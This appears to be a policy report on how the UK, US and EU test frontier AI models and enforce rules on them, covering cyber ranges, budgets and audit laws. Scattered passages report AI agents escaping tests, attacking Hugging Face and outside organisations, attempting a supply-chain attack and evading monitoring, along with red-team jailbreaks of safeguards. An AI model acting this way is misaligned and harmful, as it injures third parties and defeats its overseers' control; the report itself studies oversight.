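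The route to non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, 20 months late. AlgorithmWatch applied for data that week to find out how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI Overviews. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS told a conference that none of the applications had succeeded by mid-September.

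The process is demanding for a small group. Applicants need a data management plan and strong security, and must apply separately for each platform they want to compare. They also have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues that companies must provide are still superficial. The Commission enforces researchers' rights to public data and has fined X, but a fine that comes years later would not help a study with a two-year grant.

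Article 40 will soon cover at least part of ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it is one.

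The right to public data may be of little use for studying ChatGPT, since most conversations are private. Non-public data could be far more useful. A vetted researcher could request figures on how often users who appear to be under 18 mention self-harm, and how often ChatGPT's safeguards activate, without reading anyone's conversations. OpenAI could object that most of those conversations do not involve a search, so how useful Article 40 is for studying harm to teenagers depends heavily on whether the Commission applies it to ordinary chat.

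## What can governments' own testing teams do?

A government can fund evaluators for years, give them intelligence about real attackers, and legally require companies to cooperate. No government testing team for frontier AI has all three advantages. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has money and staff but no legal power over companies. The EU's AI Office has legal power but a small evaluation unit. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has little money and no legal power, although most of the companies it tests are American.

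| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office evaluation unit (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Study the most serious risks from advanced AI and inform the government | Evaluate advanced models, with a focus on national security and foreign AI | Evaluate the most advanced models and how companies manage their risks |
| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
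| Staff | About 100 in May 2026, including non-technical staff | $10 million would pay for about 28 technical staff at most | 36 in July 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to request access since August 2026 |
| Publication | Publishes many results and keeps others private | Stopped publishing its own reports on models in 2026 | Publishes guidance and workshop reports |
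| Legal power over companies | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |

The $80 million is an estimate based on an Associated Press report that CAISSI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. The figure of 28 staff comes from dividing the $10 million by $350,000, which is the full yearly cost of one technical employee as estimated by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. CAISSI also has to pay for computing power and contractors, so the real number of staff is probably lower.

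### How Britain built its institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. They told him AI's abilities were accelerating, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders on AI safety.

The AI Security Institute hired quickly. Its *Updates on AISI's work* records 23 new researchers between October 2023 and early February 2024, along with leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. Two years later it had roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

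Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and some described the job to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty." That appeal works best on people who already worry about AI and can afford the lower pay. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

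AISI's annual budget is about $80 million, eight times the roughly $10 million that the US centre was due to receive in 2026. The New York Times compares that $10 million with the institute's £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, which is nearly fifty times as much. The annual comparison is fairer because £360 million would fund AISI for about six years.

### Access by agreement

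AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it has to make testing useful to the company. Its red team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute shares such results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The company gets free testing from skilled attackers, some of whom can consult intelligence agencies about real threats.

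By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release. It has since described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

These relationships mattered in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. But the arrangements are voluntary, so a company can stop cooperating at any time.

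The agreements also limit what AISI can learn. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. They can show that a model's safeguards fail, but would struggle to determine whether something in training made the model deceptive. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Secrecy makes sense for instructions that would help someone build a weapon, but outsiders cannot tell whether a finding was kept private because it was dangerous or because it would embarrass a company.

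Testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI) has also put outsiders at risk. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services it relies on. In October AISI described changes to the security of its tests and said that work remained. Companies can reasonably ask about that security before sending AISI a dangerous model, although OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in the same year.

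### The Zero Energy test

AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can safely let a model attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones," a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Within months, OpenAI models beat a much harder range called Zero Energy. The table combines results from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2 December 2026).

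| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company network) | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
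| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts each, so the difference between their results could easily be due to chance. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under those conditions above about 78% at the 95% confidence level.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing a cyber range called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one did not, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it without human help. AISI said they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own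 tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost an estimated $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median prices, all 23 successful runs would have cost less than $7,000, so paying the skilled people who built the range probably cost much more than the computing power. The range also lost most of its value as a measure of progress the first time AISI used it, because a test that a model always passes cannot show whether the next model is better. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

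Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out why the result does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.
- No security team was watching the network. A real team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical attack.
- A setup error gave the model a head start.

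The effect of the setup error is the hardest to assess, because AISI would have to repeat the test without the error to find out how much it helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures suggest that the error did not make the range easy. The missing safeguards may be less reassuring than readers would like, since AISI's red team got past an earlier model's safeguards in a few hours. But extracting hacking tips is much easier than keeping a model working on an attack all day without triggering a safeguard.

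AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking ability. OpenAI gives two ways to reach that threshold. A model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second but much weaker evidence for the first, because it is a single simulated network.

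OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model in November, so AISI's result confirmed a risk that the company had already disclosed. An outside test would matter more if a company claimed its model was below the threshold. The result was still useful to people who defend networks. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, NCSC told all organisations that the progress of frontier models changes the risks they face.

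### The American centre

The US government founded its testing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. The following month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the centre evaluate American and foreign models, develop standards and bring AI experts into government. The centre became CAISSI in 2026, after the president ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

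The centre's budget has not kept pace with these duties. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that the centre had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the Action Plan $84 million. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, before it had seen what Mythos Preview could do. IFP wants a bigger centre, but its higher estimate is close to what Britain already spends on AISI.

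The centre's leadership has also been unstable. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has since been acting director alongside his main job.

In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Some of the centre's work has still reached the public through partners. In July, AISI published a joint assessment with the centre, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models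 in hacking ability. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks of using models in chemistry, as the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, FedScoop, 2026). Neither replaces what the centre stopped publishing, because a benchmark gives others a way to test models and the Kimi K3 assessment was about a foreign competitor.

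### Should CAISSI answer to the White House?

Two former officials told the Associated Press about the request that CAISSI staff report informally to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more specific account from the news site The Information, in which three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

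Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. CAISI has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing models before release, and a worrying result comes too late if it reaches the president's advisers after the launch. IFP gives an example of poor coordination from the spring, when the agency that protects critical American infrastructure still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after the model's announcement.

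Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Without falsifying anything, an adviser who wanted a launch to go ahead could ask for another round of checks or decide that a finding was too uncertain to pass on. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the centre no longer publishes its own reports. The rules for the tests are also partly secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

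Closeness to political leaders is not harmful in itself. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister, and AISI still publishes findings about leading companies' models. The American arrangement is worse because it combines political control with secrecy and a director who could lose the job at any time. If CAISSI published at least a summary of every evaluation by a fixed deadline, with classified details removed, the White House could still get early briefings and the public would have some protection against results being withheld.

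### The AI Office's 36 evaluators

The EU's AI Office employed 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, published just before those powers began on 2 August 2026. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a combined figure of 71 for that unit and the one responsible for regulation and compliance, so the second unit had about 35 people if both figures describe the same period. The whole office is larger because it also has units that promote AI research and use. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff in total when it set up the office in 2024, but that total is a poor measure of how many people can run an evaluation.

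The 36 people have to cover four risks that Commission guidance identifies: biological attacks, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation. An even split would put nine people, including managers, on each risk.

The Commission has advertised contract posts in both units and expects about 40 more positions during 2027. If it fills them all, the two units will grow by more than half, but it has not said how many will go to evaluation. New staff will arrive at least five months after the office's powers began. Until then, the office can rely on outsiders, such as METR and the Commission's scientific panel.

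The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its external evaluators struggled for months to obtain some frontier models for testing, including Mythos. The Commission has promised a blueprint for "structured access." The office also depends on companies to tell it about problems. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that Brussels learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a corporate blog.

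The EU AI Office can now demand documents and run its own evaluations, but Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still decide much of what those documents mean, because they choose what counts as "safe," which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. The law does not require them to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public classification of such decisions, which would let a small unit compare how two companies reached their conclusions without first reconstructing each company's reasoning from hundreds of pages.

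### Why AISI can do more than the others

Pay rules explain only part of the difference between AISI and CAISI. AISI's highest salary for staff below senior leadership is worth almost exactly as much as the maximum on the main US federal pay scale. CAISI may find it harder to recruit at that salary because American AI companies pay so much. IFP notes that CAISI's parent institute has special authority to pay senior researchers more, but CAISI can hardly use that authority on a budget of $10 million.

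Money therefore explains most of the difference in size between AISI and CAISSI, but not why CAISSI lost two directors in a year or stopped publishing. Differences in political protection explain those events better. A Conservative government created AISI, a Labour one kept it, and both treated it as a national achievement. This protection is informal. AISI belongs to a government department, and a future minister could silence it too.

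Access agreements best explain why AISI could test Mythos Preview within days while the AI Office was still trying to obtain it. In April, neither could compel Anthropic to provide access. AISI had tested Anthropic's models since at least 2024 and could offer useful technical advice. The AI Office had less of a track record and would soon be able to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which gave Anthropic a reason to be careful about what it volunteered. The office's new powers may get it access to models, but it will need many more evaluators to use that access well.

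CAISSI's most urgent need is probably political protection. A budget of $84 million would fund more evaluations, but the public would gain little from them if the White House withheld the results.

### How smaller countries can pool their work

Most countries cannot afford an institute like AISI. Suppose four governments each employ ten evaluators. A government that tries to cover the AI Office's four risks alone has two or three people for each risk. If the governments instead take one risk each and share their results, all four get the work of a ten-person team on every risk.

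Several governments have worked together on testing. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute described a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, met in Seoul in 2026 to work on common practices. Countries can also contribute expertise that a large institute lacks, such as native speakers' ability to check whether a model's safeguards work in their language.

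The results of joint tests are comparable only if every team uses the same model version, scaffolding and token budget. AISI has made this easier by releasing its testing software, Inspect, for free in April 2024 and parts of its other research software in June 2026. But a fault in shared software could produce the same wrong result in every country, so at least one partner should repeat important tests with its own tools.

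Bilateral agreements between institutes vary in what they cover. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange experts. By the end of that year they had jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The UK institute, AISI, announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026 that covers good practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings. In a joint statement in June, the UK and Germany committed to work together on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. AISI's summaries of these two agreements do not mention shared access to models. Companies give AISI access to unreleased models under separate agreements with them, so it probably could not share those models with Australia or Germany without the companies' permission.

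Small countries can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A country that tests only open-weight models therefore learns about the models criminals can already download, and gets a slightly dated estimate of what closed models can do. The largest open-weight models are expensive to run (Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters), so partners may need to share computers as well as staff.

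EU members already pool their work through the AI Office. Hungary has proposed also placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. This would give all 27 countries a view of internal systems that few of them could negotiate alone. But staffing even three or four teams would take a large share of the office's 36 evaluators.

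## How does a regulator turn technical evidence into enforcement?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not forbid companies to build a model that can hack into other people's networks, so to punish a provider, the European Commission has to show that the provider neglected one of these duties. A test that proves a model dangerous is only the first step, because the provider may have assessed the danger properly and taken reasonable precautions.

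Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A provider could try to gain time by presenting a heavily retrained model as an update to an old one, so the AI Office may need an engineer even to determine which rules apply.

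### From dialogue to formal questions

The AI Office starts with "technical compliance dialogues," in which its staff discuss safety practices with a provider. The European Commission describes these as a "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough. Dialogue is quick, and a company may speak more openly when it isn't facing a fine.

The officials need to know what a reassuring answer might leave out. For example, OpenAI's low figure for unmonitored agent traffic did not show that some monitors were not running on its hacking tests. If a regulator did not think to ask about such gaps, a provider could hold friendly meetings with it for months without lying or revealing anything important.

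The next step is a formal request for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first on 24 August 2026. It was titled "Simple request for information," but Mätzler did not consider it simple. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which contains their duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security.

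Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the main subjects in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*:

- how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

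The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions, but she said some providers had received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A provider can therefore use close contact with the Commission to delay the stage at which its answers have legal consequences.

If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Writing the questions takes technical skill, because a company can answer a vague question truthfully without revealing much. For example, if the AI Office asks, "What access do you give outside evaluators?", a company that let one evaluator read a model's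 reasoning for three days could truthfully reply that it provides grey-box access before release.

A better request would ask for a list of every outside evaluation in the past year, with the version tested, the number of days, the token budget, whether the safeguards were on, and what the company removed from the report. A vague answer would leave obvious blanks. A false entry would be fairly easy to prove because the evaluator would have its own records.

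### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The first serious test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

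The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Even if the investigations opened in December, they would begin about five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

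The companies may have a good legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption might put the incidents out of the AI Office's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

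Technical evidence could help settle whether the exemption applies. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, which fits the exemption well. But METR traced about 5% of them to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in June, and OpenAI would find it much harder to describe testing that model as research before release. However, METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI chose to share. To make this argument in a formal case, the AI Office would probably need the logs and someone who could trace each agent to the model that ran it.

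### Testing a model under legal powers

If documents do not answer the question, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure. On paper, it allows deeper access than any evaluator in the earlier sections obtained by agreement. The Commission can demand everything an employee can use and more, including the model's source code, its weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs.

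Two of the Commission's powers address common complaints from evaluators. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for its access, so a provider cannot slow the tests with tight query limits. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the testers did, since the company could otherwise train its next model on the test questions.

The Commission has to specify the technical means and conditions in its decision before its testers have worked with the system, which is the weak point. If it asked for the weights but not the scaffolding, its staff might test a weaker agent than customers use. If it asked for an ordinary interface without mentioning safety filters, the provider could supply a model that refuses many of the testers' questions. Providers are not allowed to impose restrictions that seriously hinder a suitable evaluation, but the testers would first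 have to notice such restrictions.

Independent experts could supply the missing skills. When the Commission appoints one, it must consider shared ownership, staff or funding, and any contract with the provider or a competitor in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not ban these ties outright, but most experienced evaluators of frontier models work under agreements with the companies, so a strict reading could exclude many of them. Providers can also submit reasoned objections to an expert, and a company that wanted to delay a test could object to every qualified candidate. The AI Office would need to know the field well enough to tell a real conflict of interest from a delaying tactic.

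### Orders, withdrawals and fines

After finding a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour.

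The value of a binding commitment depends on how well its technical terms are defined. If Anthropic had committed in early 2026 to monitor all activity by its coding agents, an official unaware of the gaps METR found in that monitoring might have accepted the commitment and recorded the problem as solved. The AI Office should therefore test a remedy before accepting it and again some months later, ideally with attacks that the provider has not seen.

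In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a provisional finding of a breach, but it must show a risk of serious harm. Evidence of that risk has to be ready quickly, and misjudging an uncertain test result could block a safe model or leave a dangerous one available.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would exceed €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. Outside technical experts hired by the provider can usually see the Commission's unredacted evidence, under confidentiality rules.

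Those experts would look for every weakness described in the earlier sections, such as a small sample, poor scaffolding or a model that recognised it was being tested. The AI Office therefore needs to keep the same full records that it should demand from a contractor, because a test that persuades researchers can still be too poorly documented to support a fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. Orders to change a model lose their value much sooner. By December 2026, OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, so an order to fix GPT-5.6 Sol would have protected fewer people then than in July. In slow cases, the Commission would do better to demand changes to the company's testing and monitoring, because those changes also affect its next model.

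Enforcement under the Digital Services Act suggests that an investigation can have some effect before any fine. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the main duties began to apply. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that other platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating.

### What American laws check

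Most American laws on frontier models require companies to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents. The laws differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company checks the plans.

| Law or proposal | Status | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | None required |
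| Illinois's SB 315 | Legislature approved it around the end of May 2026; the governor was eager to sign | Annual independent audit |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Audits by organisations with a federal licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 | Independent audits |
| Anthropic's bill | Private draft, leaked in October 2026 | Evaluators would need no licence |

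Under SB 53, a developer generally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but not if it does so in a test designed to draw out that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer's duty to report something like it could depend on what the test was designed to find. The state would need technical staff to challenge the developer's account of the test's purpose.

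SB 53 gives outside evaluators no right of access. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without outside verification, the state will probably catch only fairly egregious cases. It also criticizes the law for setting no minimum standard, so a company could honestly write that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant.

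Illinois's bill, SB 315, addresses the first criticism by requiring independent auditors to check every year whether a developer follows its own published protocols. The law firm Akerman wrote that it would be the first state law to require such audits of frontier developers. But an audit against a weak protocol is a weak check. If a company promises to "consider" outside testing before a release, an auditor can confirm only that somebody considered it. A developer would have a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones before the first audit.

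NetChoice, a technology industry trade group, objected that companies could not comply with the bill. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million from January 2028. NetChoice has an interest in defeating the bill, but it is right about the missing standards. Its claim that companies could not comply is weaker, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a test on the date it claims without a settled science of AI risk. A fixed deadline would also give assessors a reason to train staff, which they lack while audits are voluntary.

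### Who would license the evaluators?

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further than Illinois. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of CAISI (now CAISSI) would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. In July, the two representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* says this bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports.

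California has also considered licensing. *SB 813* would have a state agency begin selecting and regulating verification organisations by January 2028. The agency would have to judge whether an organisation can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable methods for doing so.

Evaluators lack protection from the companies they assess, and requiring developers to hire licensed auditors could provide it. An auditor that could lose its licence has a reason to resist pressure from a developer. But the licensing body has to be able to recognise bad work. Officials who cannot read a transcript or judge a sample would tend to check whether applicants have written policies and enough insurance. Large consultancies could meet those requirements more easily than a ten-person team with better engineers.

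The American centre would struggle to do this well with its 2026 budget. The state of the science is also a problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that there is little agreement about the key risks and that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended. A licence granted now would probably have to cover only narrow tasks, such as testing safeguards or checking incident records, and expire within a year or two.

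Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. A judge asked to find that a catastrophe was imminent would need strong technical evidence within days. Without a licensing system, the government would have to produce that evidence itself or persuade the judge that a private evaluator was competent.

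OpenAI's federal blueprint, published on 2 June, would write recent state laws, including the Illinois bill, into federal law and then override the states. It would also strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). One national audit would be cheaper for companies than several different ones. But if Congress overrode the states before CAISI had enough staff, there might be nobody left to enforce the rules.

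### A law without the people to enforce it

New York City has tried to regulate AI through private audits. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audits neglected accuracy, but enforcement turned out to be an even bigger problem.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, because the employer may not have used a hiring tool or may have decided that the law did not apply. The law covers only tools that replace human decisions or substantially assist them, and employers decide for themselves whether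 their tools meet that description.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have investigated, but it relied mainly on complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, found that the department had received two complaints in that period. Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, so few would know to complain. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

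The department reviewed 32 companies for compliance and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The comparison shows how much the department missed in the cases it reviewed, but the companies were not a random sample, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many employers across the city break the law.

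Much of this checking consisted of visiting a company's website, finding the audit and comparing it with the legal requirements, which takes no machine learning expertise. The city could have done that with a short checklist and some training, and used a specialist only for disputes over whether the law covered a tool. It could also have required every large employer to state whether it used such a tool, because a false statement is easier to investigate than a missing document.

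According to Mätzler, the AI Office has created channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Whistleblowers can report things that no customer would see. But New York's experience suggests that the office should also inspect companies nobody has complained about.

### Test, license or check the company's evidence?

A regulator that tests models itself gets evidence that the company did not produce. It can also keep its methods secret from the company and use classified information about attackers. Such a regulator usually fails by falling behind, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its Zero Energy range. A small team that tests a few models well may have to leave most others untested.

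Mistakes by government testers may go unnoticed. Under an executive order from June 2026, the US government is building a classified benchmark to decide which models it will ask to examine for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency would set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check this work. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI developers for money. Their review would take time but give people outside the agency a chance to find errors.

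A regulator that licenses private evaluators can use far more people than it could hire, and companies can pay for them. When this arrangement fails, it is typically because auditors are lenient with the companies that choose them, as they were under Gujarat's old system. A licensing body can prevent some of this by assigning auditors and repeating part of their work, but then it needs its own testers.

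Checking the company's own evidence is the least expensive approach, and it uses what the company already knows. A regulator can start immediately, and false statements can carry penalties. But the company decides what to measure and how to describe it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the European groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain warned that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results.

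A regulator can verify a good deal by checking a random sample. Suppose a provider's safety report contains 50 factual claims, of which five are false. If the regulator checks ten claims at random, the chance that it misses all five is:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31

By checking ten claims at random, the regulator therefore has about a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim. Checking 20 would raise that to about 93%. But if only one claim is false, ten checks have a 20% chance of finding it. Random checks are likely to catch habitual exaggeration but can easily miss a single carefully chosen lie, so the regulator should always check the claims on which the decision to release a model depends.

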